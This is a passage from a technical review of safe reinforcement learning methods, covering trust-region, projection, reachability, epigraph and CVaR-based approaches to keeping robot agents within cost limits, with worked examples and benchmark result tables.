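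In the second step, the actor learns to imitate q by supervised learning, maximising E_q[log π(a|s)] subject to its own KL bound. If this bound is tighter than the first one and the old policy met the limit, the next reweighting can still reach the old policy, so it has a solution even after a bad actor update. When Liu and colleagues removed the second bound, the agent failed to meet the limit on a Car Button task and got less reward on two others.

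CVPO solves for λ again on every batch, so λ isn't carried over from earlier batches and can't lag behind the policy. However, CVPO's guarantee for a single update is the same kind as MICE's and just as loose. With γ = 0.99 and a KL bound of 0.01 on the actor, a policy that meets the limit can still exceed it after one update by 1,500 times the largest expected change in cost in any state.

The KL bounds also limit how much errors in the cost critic can lower the estimated cost in one update. Suppose the errors are normally distributed across the policy's actions with a standard deviation of 0.5. Reweighting the actions with a KL divergence of at most 0.1 can then lower the average estimate by at most 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.22 through errors alone. Picking the lowest of ten independent estimates would lower it by about 0.77 on average. The errors can still add up over many updates.

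In ten runs on each of five tasks, CVPO kept to the cost limit better than SAC, TD3 and DDPG with PID multipliers, and its rewards remained high. All the agents used critics of the same size and trained their cost critics in the same way, so the advantage probably comes from the policy update. Late in training, even the upper quartile of CVPO's episode cost was below the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that CVPO meets the constraint in each state, but their constraint averages over states, and a quartile of episode costs can't show whether any particular state meets it. They name better estimation of future cost as an open problem.

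### Trust regions and old data

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), from Joshua Achiam and colleagues' *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), also solves a small constrained problem at every update, but directly in the actor's parameters. It treats the changes in return and cost as linear in those parameters, and it allows only steps within a *trust region*, a maximum KL divergence from the current policy. The cost constraint is

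J_c(π) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d′.

The cost advantage A_c is the extra discounted cost of an action compared with the policy's average action in the same state. If the current policy has a discounted cost of 3.0, the limit is 2.5 and γ is 0.99, the new policy's average cost advantage must be −0.005 or lower.

CPO needs data from the current policy for both terms. J_c(π) must be the cost of the current policy, and the advantages must cover the states that this policy visits. The new policy will visit slightly different states, and the bound on the resulting error depends on how far the new policy is from the one that gathered the data. A trust region keeps that distance small only if the current policy gathered the data.

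Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, adapt the idea to a replay buffer. They weight each stored advantage by π′(a|s)/μ(a|s), where π′ is the new policy and μ the one that gathered the transition, so an action that π′ would choose twice as often counts double. These weights correct the mix of actions but leave the mix of states as it was. The remaining error in the cost estimate is at most

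4γA_max D(μ, π′) D(π, π′) / (1 − γ)²,

where A_max is the largest cost advantage and D is the largest gap between two policies' action probabilities in any state. Old data do no harm if the new policy barely differs from the current one, because the second distance is then close to zero. But the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, A_max = 1 and both distances at 0.01, it permits an error of about 4, more than the whole limit of 2.5.

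Kim and Oh therefore leave this term out of the update and shrink the trust region as the policy drifts from the buffer. Their usual KL bound is 0.001. If the divergence between the buffer's policies and the current one is also 0.001, the bound on the next step falls to 0.00038, and at 0.01 to 0.00008. An agent that learned from very old data would therefore hardly change its policy. Their buffer holds only 50,000 or 100,000 steps, depending on the task, which is at most a tenth of what Li and colleagues store, so the data are never very old.

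Their constraint applies to the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, which the next section examines. They assume that the discounted cost is normally distributed, so with α = 0.125 its mean plus 1.65 standard deviations must stay within the limit. With α = 1, the method becomes an off-policy CPO. The mean comes from the costs of newly gathered steps, usually 1,000 per update. The standard deviation and the advantages also depend on learned cost critics.

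When Kim and Oh gave replayed data to their on-policy method as if it were fresh, without correcting for old data, the agent broke the limit more often. On PointGoal1, with five runs per setting, increasing the data per update from 2,000 to 10,000 steps cut the violations during training from 85,211 to 27,951, but the total reward also fell from 17.1 to 14.6.

### Projecting each action

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, turn the limit on a whole run into a limit on each action. In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity that never rises along a system's path and so proves that the system is stable. Here the quantity is future cost plus an allowance. The method starts from a baseline policy that meets the limit and takes the action a_B in state s. Every new action must satisfy

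Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, a_B) ≤ (1 − γ)(d′ − J_c(baseline)).

The right-hand side spreads the gap between the limit and the baseline cost over time. With a limit of 2.5, a baseline cost of 2.0 and γ = 0.99, each action may add at most 0.005. The discounted sum of these additions is at most 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, so the new policy's cost is at most 2.5. This holds whichever states the new policy visits, because the condition applies in every state, but it requires an exact Q_c.

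To enforce the condition, Chow and colleagues approximate Q_c near a_B by a straight line with slope g, the gradient of Q_c with respect to the action. They then replace the actor's proposal with the nearest action that satisfies the approximate condition. With a single constraint the answer is

a_safe = a − m g, where m = max(0, (g·(a − a_B) − b) / (g·g)),

and b is the allowance per step. The factor m is a multiplier for this state only, and a formula supplies it, so it has no learning rate.

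Suppose a hazard lies ahead of Car on the left, the baseline forces are (0.6, 0.2) for the left and right wheels, and g is (−2, 1). The actor proposes (0.4, 0.5), which by the linear estimate adds 0.7 to the cost. Then m = (0.7 − 0.005)/5 = 0.139, and the corrected forces are (0.678, 0.361). They add exactly 0.005. (The paper prints the formula with a plus sign in front of the multiplier. In this example, the plus sign would give (0.122, 0.639) and an added cost of 1.395, so the correction would steer the robot towards the hazard.)

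The linear approximation is reliable only near a_B. The correction can also become very large if the baseline is over the limit, because b is then negative and every action must lower the cost. If the critic is nearly flat, with a gradient of length 0.001, lowering the cost by 0.005 requires changing the forces by 5, but they range only from −1 to 1.

Chow and colleagues also tried projecting the actor's parameters instead of its actions. If the per-state conditions are averaged over states, this version becomes CPO without its line search. In simulated locomotion and gathering tasks, both versions quickly brought the cost below the limit, while the Lagrangian agents' cost hovered around it. The off-policy agents, built on DDPG, usually learned faster than those built on PPO but controlled violations less tightly, which they attribute to the outdated mix of states in the replay buffer. In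 a simulated robot navigation task with 50 runs, every method ended above the limit. The projection can be relied on to enforce the limit only when the cost critic and the linear approximation are accurate enough.

### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight on an empty floor as beside a hazard. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) replaces it with a network λ(s), so that each state can have its own multiplier. The limit then applies to the discounted future cost from each state instead of to an average.

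Such networks are hard to train because raising λ in one state also changes it in others. Suppose the network is linear, its features for two neighbouring states have length 1, and their inner product is 0.8. One state is dangerous, with a violation of 1, and the other is safe, with a violation of −0.1. The usual gradient update changes λ in the safe state in proportion to 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so λ rises there although it should fall, and the agent becomes too cautious around hazards. When the agent later avoids the dangerous state, that state becomes rarer in the data, and updates for other states can erase its penalty. These networks also suffer from the delay that makes a single multiplier oscillate.

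Zhang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty with coefficient ρ and train the network by regression towards

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ(F(s) − d_s)),

where F(s) is the estimated future cost and d_s is the limit for each state. Wherever the target is positive, the first regression step has the same direction as the old update. The later steps differ only if the target stays fixed while the network moves towards it. In the example, they would then push λ in the safe state back down. The algorithm takes five steps at a time, once every 200 policy updates.

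On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs each, this agent had the best overall balance of return and cost. SAC with a single multiplier and SAC with an ordinary multiplier network both oscillated strongly. Replacing the regression with gradient ascent also made training less stable. The learned multipliers were plausible, since λ increased around the obstacles as the robot's speed rose, and a faster robot needs more distance to brake.

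The convergence proof assumes that expected return is concave in the policy and cost is convex in every state. In the earlier example, averaging two good steering angles led straight through a hazard, so even simple navigation violates this assumption. Some states also can't meet the limit. The experiments use d_s = 0.1 by default, but a state inside a hazard has a future cost of at least 1 under any policy. Its target therefore rises every time it appears in a batch, and the network can spread the increase to nearby states. The method estimates F(s) with two learned cost critics and takes the larger value.

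### The unspent budget as part of the state

An agent can also keep track of how much cost it has left to spend. In Sauté RL, which Aivar Sootla and colleagues published in 2022, the state includes the unspent fraction z of the budget. Without discounting, z starts at 1 and changes by

z′ = z − c/d.

With d = 25, each step in a hazard lowers z by 0.04. After 10 such steps z is 0.6, and the 26th makes it negative. From then on the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. Because the policy sees z, it can take a shortcut through a hazard early in an episode and avoid hazards once the budget is nearly gone. A policy that sees only the robot's surroundings can't adapt to the remaining budget in this way.

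Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, work out how large the penalty must be in a closely related version, which adds the accumulated cost to the state. An episode with total cost D keeps its full return if D ≤ d and loses λD otherwise. With an infinite λ, the optimal policy never exceeds the limit in any episode, provided some policy can achieve this. A finite λ is enough to meet the average limit if

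λ ≥ (R_free − R_strict) / φ.

R_free is the best return without a limit, and R_strict is the best return when every episode must stay within the limit. φ is d minus the largest expected cost any policy can incur when episodes that exceed the limit count as zero cost.

In the two-policy example, R_free is 10, R_strict is 0 and φ is 25, so λ = 0.4 is sufficient. Fast driving then scores 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −10, so the agent always drives safely and gets a return of 0 instead of the 5 that the average limit would allow. The agent can recover the lost return if it can switch policies during an episode and if reward and cost arrive evenly. It then drives fast until it has used up the budget and safely after that, for a return of 5 and a cost of 25 in every episode.

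This approach needs no cost critic, because the agent adds up the cost it has incurred. But the reward critic is harder to train, because it must predict whether the agent will exceed the cost limit. The penalty also jumps abruptly at the limit. With λ = 0.4, a cost of 25 incurs no penalty and a cost of 26 incurs a penalty of 10.4. SAC uses the lower of two reward estimates, which helps because an estimate that misses a future penalty is too high.

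Jiang and colleagues discount reward but not cost, so their formula divides each penalty by γ^t to cancel the discount. At step 1,000 with γ = 0.99, this multiplies the penalty by about 23,000, and few critics could learn from penalties that large. The formula would suit short episodes or a discount factor very close to 1.

### The worst future violation instead of the sum

Reachability methods estimate whether the agent will ever enter an unsafe state. They need a safety margin g(s), such as the signed distance to the nearest hazard, which is positive outside hazards and negative inside them. The safety critic estimates the smallest future margin, so a robot that briefly enters a hazard gets the same value as one that stays at the same depth for 60 steps. These methods therefore suit a limit of zero unsafe steps but can't express a limit of 25.

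Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use the safety value as a ceiling on the task value. Leaving out the adversarial disturbances in their formulation, the combined value is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min(r, g) + γ min(r + E[max Q(s′, a′)], Q_safe(s, a)).

Suppose driving straight on has a task value of 12 and a safety value of −5, while steering around has values of 11 and 30. If we ignore the first term, which has a weight of only 0.01, the combined values are about −5 and 11. The agent steers around without a multiplier, and no reward could make the unsafe action look better.

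The ceiling must not get in the way of safe actions, so the designer multiplies the margin by a constant K. The proof requires

K ≥ (2 − γ) r_max / ((1 − γ) δ),

where r_max is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value over all safe policies and states before scaling. For r_max = 1, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, K must be at least 1,010. With K = 50, a safe action whose value before scaling is 0.1 would have a ceiling of 5 and lose much of a task value of 11. But K also multiplies the safety critic's errors. Rao and colleagues recommend tuning it as high as practical and concede that neural networks invalidate the strict guarantee.

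With a cost limit of zero, the JointSAC agent averaged a cost of at most 0.03 in each of 11 environments, with five training runs and 300 test episodes per run. SAC-Lagrangian's average cost was as high as 17.06, though its return was sometimes higher than JointSAC's. On one version of the velocity-limited ant, SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 1,252 at a cost of 0.12, while JointSAC had a return of 941 at zero cost. A zero limit, also used in the heat-pump study, is the hardest setting for a Lagrangian method.

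Reachability methods can still use a multiplier. Simsir and colleagues use one to weight their safety critic's prediction, which always lies between 0 and 1 and so can't diverge as their baseline's cost critic did.

### The epigraph form and a vehicle study

The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph. The epigraph form of a constrained problem introduces a bound b on the task cost, which is the quantity the agent would minimise if safety were no concern. For a given b, the agent minimises

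max(V_safe, V_task − b),

where V_safe is the worst future violation, negative if the agent stays safe, and V_task is the total task cost. If the minimum is zero or less, some policy is safe and has a task cost of at most b. An outer search then finds the smallest such b.

Suppose a car can stay in its lane, with a task cost of 4 and a violation of 0.2, or swerve, with a task cost of 6 and a violation of −0.3. Each option's score is the larger of its violation and its task cost minus the bound b. For b = 5 the scores are 0.2 and 1, both above zero. For b = 6 swerving scores 0, so 6 is the smallest workable bound. No growing weight multiplies the safety term, so a long run of violations doesn't inflate the actor's gradient.

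Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, tested this form on a car that had to follow a reference path while avoiding one parked and one moving vehicle. The policy takes b as an input, and a bisection search uses the learned safety critic to choose b at each moment. To allow for the critic's errors, the search targets a predicted violation of −0.05 instead of 0.

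After training in simulation, the learned controller ran on the car's onboard computer in vehicle-in-the-loop tests. The table shows the results in six fixed scenarios, two each for lane changes, overtaking and junctions. UFTSTC is a conventional controller that involves no learning.

| Controller | Scenarios without a safety violation | Task cost across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Epigraph form | 6 of 6 | 2.9 to 5.7 |
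| DDPG-Lagrangian | 4 of 6 | 8.4 to 12.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 of 6 | 0.9 to 11.6 |
| UFTSTC | 4 of 6 | 6.6 to 9.4 |

The evidence is limited because each learned controller was trained with only one random seed, and each controller drove each scenario only once in the comparison. Yang and colleagues repeated only one scenario, three times, with the epigraph controller. Those repeats show that the trained controller behaves consistently, but another training run could have produced a different controller.

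The epigraph controller also differs from DDPG-Lagrangian in more than how it treats the limit. It learns from fresh data with PPO's loss, whereas DDPG learns off-policy, and Yang and colleagues attribute part of DDPG's slow learning to its exploration. PPO-Lagrangian is the closer comparison, and there the gap is larger. But the Lagrangian form they describe penalises only positive violations, so its multiplier can rise but never fall. A multiplier that also falls when the policy is safe might have done better. Yang and colleagues did not test the epigraph form with a replay buffer, so for off-policy training it remains an idea to try.

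### Where the estimation error goes

All of these methods avoid a learned multiplier that accumulates past violations, except the multiplier network and Simsir and colleagues' use of reachability. The methods differ more in how they respond to a wrong cost estimate. For example, a critic's estimates might be 20% too low everywhere when the episode limit is 25.

| Method | Does a learned multiplier accumulate? | Effect of the underestimate |
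|---|---|---|
| CVPO | No | True cost settles at 31.25 |
| Trust region or projection, with measured cost | No | True cost returns to 25 |
| Multiplier network | Yes, in every state | Each state can exceed its limit by 25% |
| Budget as state | No | None, as it has no cost critic |
| Reachability ceiling or epigraph form | No | None, as the boundary is at zero |

CVPO compares the critic's cost estimate with the limit, as a critic-driven multiplier does, so the critic's full error enters the comparison. Trust-region and projection methods can instead measure the current cost and use the critic only to estimate how an update will change it. If the measured cost is 20, an update predicted to add 5 might actually add 6.25. The excess then appears in the next measurement, and the following update brings the cost down to about 24.7. The projection can't correct the error this way if its baseline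 cost also comes from the critic.

Scaling errors don't change which states a reachability critic classifies as safe, because 80% of a negative margin is still negative. But a constant error moves the safety boundary. If the critic overestimates every margin by 0.1, the agent accepts states from which it will go up to 0.1 deep into a hazard. The epigraph controller's allowance of 0.05 would cover only half of that.

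## Does meeting the average limit prevent very costly episodes?

A policy can meet an average cost limit and still have very costly episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average episode cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, yet one episode in ten costs four times the limit. A multiplier that follows the average is updated in the same way for this policy as for one that costs 10 in every episode.

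Agents can learn policies that meet the average limit but still produce very costly episodes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 in the 15% of episodes when a hidden guard is present, so its average cost is 4.7, just within the limit of 5. The long route always costs 4 but earns less reward. SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all ten training runs. This is the correct solution to the problem as posed, because the limit applied only to the average cost.

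### Measuring the tail

The usual measure of the worst episodes is the conditional value at risk,

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed. It is the average cost of the worst fraction α. With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, Tetteh and Fleming estimate it as the mean of the ten costliest, which is 100 in the opening example. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average.

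Limiting the average cost also limits the cost of the worst episodes, but only loosely. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves that, because cost is never negative, CVaR_α, the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, is at most the overall average divided by α. To guarantee that the worst tenth of episodes cost at most 25 on average, the limit on the overall average would have to be 2.5.

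Some papers use α for the size of the tail, some use it for the quantile where the tail starts, and some switch between the two. McCarthy and colleagues define α as the size of the tail, but a later formula averages the quantiles from α to 1, so α = 0.05 would cover 95% of outcomes. Kim and Oh also use both conventions. The choice affects Keswani and colleagues' bound on the share of episodes that exceed the limit when the CVaR meets it. For the worst 10% and an exponential tail, their formula gives 33% if α is read as in their main text. Their proof uses the opposite meaning, which gives the correct figure of 3.7%.

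### Worst-case soft actor-critic

Yang and colleagues limit the tail of the cost distribution in worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC). One cost network learns the mean Q_c of the discounted cost from each state and action, and a second learns the variance V_c. If the cost is normally distributed, the CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation.

To find the multiple, take a standard normal variable with density φ, and let z be the value that it exceeds with probability α. The average of the worst fraction α is (1/α) ∫ xφ(x) dx from z upwards. The derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x), so the integral equals φ(z) and the multiple is φ(z)/α. For α = 0.1, z is 1.2816 and φ(z) is 0.1755, which gives

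CVaR_0.1 = Q_c + 1.755 √V_c.

The multiple falls to 0.80 at α = 0.5 and to 0 at α = 1, where the method becomes SAC-Lagrangian.

The variance has a temporal-difference target of its own, the expected square of the cost minus the square of its expectation:

c² + 2γcQ_c′ + γ²(V_c′ + Q_c′²) − Q_c²,

where primes mark the next state and action. With c = 1, Q_c′ = 3, V_c′ = 4 and an accurate Q_c of 3.97, the target is 3.92. If Q_c is still at 3.5, the target rises to 7.43, and if Q_c is at 4.5, it is −0.57, which no variance can be. Errors in the mean therefore distort the variance as well.

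The tail estimate replaces Q_c in the losses of both the actor and the multiplier. Suppose one action has a mean cost of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 4, and another has a mean of 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. SAC-Lagrangian assigns the first a lower cost. WCSAC at α = 0.1 gives them tail estimates of 9.0 and 3.3, so it penalises the first much more. The standard deviation in WCSAC measures the randomness of the cost itself, which more data won't remove. The upper bound in CAL has a similar formula, but uses the standard deviation across critics, a measure of their disagreement that can shrink with more data.

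Yang and colleagues tested the agents on a navigation task with a single fixed hazard and a cost limit of 15 per episode, using three training runs and 100 test episodes per run.

| Agent | Average cost | CVaR at 0.1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
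| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the average limit, but practically all of its cost fell in the worst tenth of its episodes. Cost in those episodes was 2.5 times as high as in the worst tenth for the agent with no limit. Only WCSAC at α = 0.1 brought cost in the worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return of the five agents. Three runs are few for measuring rare events, though, and chance may explain some of these differences. For example, WCSAC at α = 0.9 should behave almost like SAC-Lagrangian, yet its average cost was less than a third as high.

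### Costs that do not follow a bell curve

WCSAC uses the normal distribution for convenience, following *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019). That paper adopted it because the agent needs a CVaR for every data point at every update, and a formula gives each one with little computation.

Sparse costs don't follow a normal distribution, because many episodes cost nothing and a few are very expensive. The opening example has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. A normal distribution with those values would put 37% of episodes below zero and give a CVaR at 0.1 of 62.7, when the true value is 100. The normal formula can also overestimate CVaR. If one episode in 100 costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, the true CVaR at 0.1 is again 100, but the formula gives 185.

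*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) replaces the bell curve with a quantile network. The network takes a level τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the cost that a share τ of outcomes do not exceed. In the training loss at τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low by 1 counts nine times as much as one that is too high by 1, so the estimate settles where about 10% of outcomes lie above it. To estimate the CVaR, the agent averages the network's outputs for random levels between 1 − α and 1.

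In a toy problem whose costs form two separate clusters, the quantile version met the limit at every α tested. The Gaussian version was safe only for α of 0.7 or more and became less safe as α fell. Both versions were then tested on Safety Gym, with ten runs per agent and a cost limit of 25. The entries give return, average cost and CVaR at 0.5, which is the average cost of the worse half of episodes.

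| Cost critic | PointGoal1 | CarButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 23.1 / 40.4 / 61.2 | 11.5 / 65.0 / 80.9 |
| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 19.5 / 37.2 / 38.3 | 7.1 / 58.5 / 63.0 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 15.5 / 23.4 / 28.7 | 1.4 / 24.0 / 32.3 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 9.2 / 20.8 / 22.6 | 0.6 / 16.0 / 20.1 |

Much of the improvement comes from the critic. At α = 1 neither version penalises the tail, yet only the quantile version met the average limit. In the Gaussian runs, the multiplier quickly settled at a small value while the policy was still unsafe, and Yang and colleagues infer that the critic's cost estimate had wrongly fallen below the limit. On CarButton1, however, the only agent with a safe tail did almost none of the task.

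To make training easier, the network that estimates the quantiles uses a smoothed loss, but Yang and colleagues warn that this may bias the estimated cost distribution.

### The critic's tail and the episode's tail

A distributional critic describes the discounted cost that follows from one state and action. Even with a perfect critic, the tail of that cost can be higher or lower than the tail of episode cost.

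Suppose nine layouts in ten are easy and incur no cost, while the tenth is hard and always incurs a cost of 100, spread evenly over 1,000 steps. The robot's sensors show which kind of layout it is in, so the future cost from any given state is certain and its CVaR equals its mean. Both are 0 in an easy layout and about 10, after discounting, in a hard one. The average over states is 1.0, below the converted limit of 2.5, so a multiplier that follows this average falls even though the worst tenth of episodes each incur a cost of 100. This policy violates WCSAC's formal definition of safety, which requires every state and action to meet the limit, but WCSAC's multiplier loss averages over a batch.

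The critic's tail can also overstate the risk of a costly episode. If each step has an independent 2.5% chance of a cost of 1, the discounted cost has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so its CVaR at 0.1 is about 78% above the mean. Random variation averages out more over a whole episode, so the episode's CVaR is only about 35% above its mean. Holding the critic's CVaR to 2.5 would therefore hold the episode's CVaR to about 18, below the limit of 25.

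Kim and Oh avoid the first problem by computing the CVaR of the cost from the start of the episode across all starting states, so differences between layouts add to the variance. They still discount the cost and assume it follows a normal distribution.

Safe Langevin SAC, which Keswani and colleagues published in February 2026, sets the multiplier from measured episodes instead:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (CVaR_α of recent episode costs − d)).

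If nine recent episodes cost 10 and one cost 100, their average is 19, and a multiplier based on the average would fall. This multiplier rises instead because it uses their CVaR at 0.1, which is 100. The actor still uses a quantile critic to find safer actions. "Langevin" refers to the six reward critic networks, whose updates include random noise so that they do not all converge to the same estimates.

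Keswani and colleagues prove that if the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, its estimate of CVaR over the worst fraction α of outcomes is wrong by at most δ/√α. With δ = 0.5, that is 0.7 for the worst half and 1.6 for the worst tenth. Tightening the limit by this amount would cover the error, but they don't do so because computing δ requires knowing the true distribution.

On ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five runs each, Safe Langevin SAC kept its average cost within the limit on every task and had the lowest cost on seven. On four velocity tasks, it had the highest return among the agents that met the limit. In simulated traffic with a limit of 0.1, all the agents exceeded the limit, but Safe Langevin SAC had the lowest cost.

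These results provide little evidence about very costly episodes. The tables give only average costs, each from 30 test episodes per run, and the agent trained with α = 0.5, so it limited cost over the worse half of its episodes. On the velocity-limited hopper, its average cost was 12.5, with a spread of 23.4 across runs.

### Five standard algorithms under one test

In October 2026 Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail of episode costs directly. They took the final policy of each training run, switched off its randomness and ran it for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. They call a policy *tail-safe* if its CVaR at 0.1 is at most 25, the usual limit on average cost. Besides SAC-Lagrangian, they tested four on-policy algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian (a trust-region method with a multiplier).

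| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Average cost | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
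| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Only CPO met the limit on average, so most of these rows show agents that exceeded it both on average and in the tail. CPO clearly shows that an agent can meet the average limit and still have very costly episodes, though its return was also poor. A later comparison in the same study adds PointPush1, where SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76.

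The agents may also have been undertrained. Each run lasted a million steps, whereas Ray and colleagues gave their Point agents ten million.

### Stronger constraints on navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail down with four families of stronger constraint, in 38 training runs with one random seed each:

- **Feasibility gating (13 runs):** a reachability critic decides where the agent may pursue reward.
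- **Budget as state (4 runs):** the agent observes its unspent cost allowance, as in Sauté RL.
- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs):** λ follows the CVaR of the last ten training episodes, or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- **Quantile critic (9 runs):** the actor's penalty is the CVaR for each state and action, and λ follows the measured CVaR.

Of these runs, 29 were on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1. None of the PointGoal1 policies that went through the full test was tail-safe. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, while the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the return was near zero at every setting and the CVaR was between 200 and 420.

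Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that any penalty on cost also discourages the task. That would explain the low return but not the high cost of the worst episodes. A robot that stood still outside the hazards would have a return and a cost of about zero, so the combination of low return and high tail cost points to a failure of learning. The multiplier's signal may have contributed, since the CVaR at 0.1 of ten episodes is the cost of the single worst one.

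Other evidence suggests that the tail on PointGoal1 can be controlled. McCarthy and colleagues trained agents on it for five million steps, with ten runs per method, 400-step episodes and a cost limit of 10. SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 35.1, and the worst quarter of its episodes had an average cost of 31.0. A quantile WCSAC with α = 0.25 cut that average to 10.6 with a return of 32.1. ORAC, their own method, which explores more optimistically, cut it to 10.0 with a return of 32.8. The worst quarter is a milder test than the worst tenth, but both methods reduced the tail cost by about two thirds while losing less than a tenth of the return.

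### Success on locomotion

On velocity-limited locomotion, Tetteh and Fleming found tail-safe policies with good returns. Their agent, OQ-SAC, adapts ORAC and penalises the worst quarter of the critic's predicted outcomes. They set its multiplier λ by hand for each task instead of adapting it, using 20 to 30 for locomotion and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation. The entries below give return and CVaR at 0.1, mostly averaged over three runs. The WCSAC entries are for their own Gaussian version, with λ fixed at 5.

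| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the walker; the fifth run reached 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian has no tail constraint, but it was tail-safe in every run on the ant and the walker. On the four navigation tasks in the same comparison, no method was tail-safe and no average return exceeded 8.

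OQ-SAC was also tail-safe in every run on the half-cheetah and the hopper when it penalised only the average cost, so the tail penalty was not what made it tail-safe. Its return on the hopper was higher without the tail penalty, at 1,246. Lowering the limit used in training could also make an agent tail-safe, at least in single runs. SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on the half-cheetah with an internal limit of 10 (return 1,693) and on the hopper with a limit of 5 (return 1,000). PPO-Lagrangian became tail-safe on the hopper with a limit of 5 (return 1,319), but not on the half-cheetah with any of the limits tried.

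### Why locomotion and not navigation?

Tetteh and Fleming argue that the tail of the cost distribution can be controlled when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in all of its half-cheetah episodes and 99.5% of its walker episodes, with median returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

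A tail-safe policy has frequent safe episodes by definition, because if the ten costliest of 100 episodes average at most 25, at least 91 episodes must be within the limit. The frequency of safe episodes therefore describes tail safety more than it explains it. A plausible cause is that a runner's cost depends mainly on its own speed, which it can hold below the threshold in every episode, whereas a navigating robot faces a new layout each time.

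They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one run per setting and λ fixed at 0.06.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

Tail cost generally rose with the number of hazards and was too high in every setting. This was true even with one hazard, where 90% of episodes were safe and those episodes had an average return of 28.0. A larger λ might have lowered the tail cost, but the test used the same λ throughout.

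Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that methods controlled the tail only on locomotion tasks, so they can't separate the effect of the cost pattern from that of the task type. Most of their results come from three runs, and each tail estimate uses ten episodes. Such estimates are noisy and tend to be low. If each episode has a 10% chance of a cost of 100 and otherwise has zero cost, the true CVaR at 0.1 is 100. A test of 100 episodes will give about 88 on average, because some tests contain fewer than ten high-cost episodes, and having more than ten can't raise the estimate above 100.

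## Can the limit hold while the agent is still gathering data?

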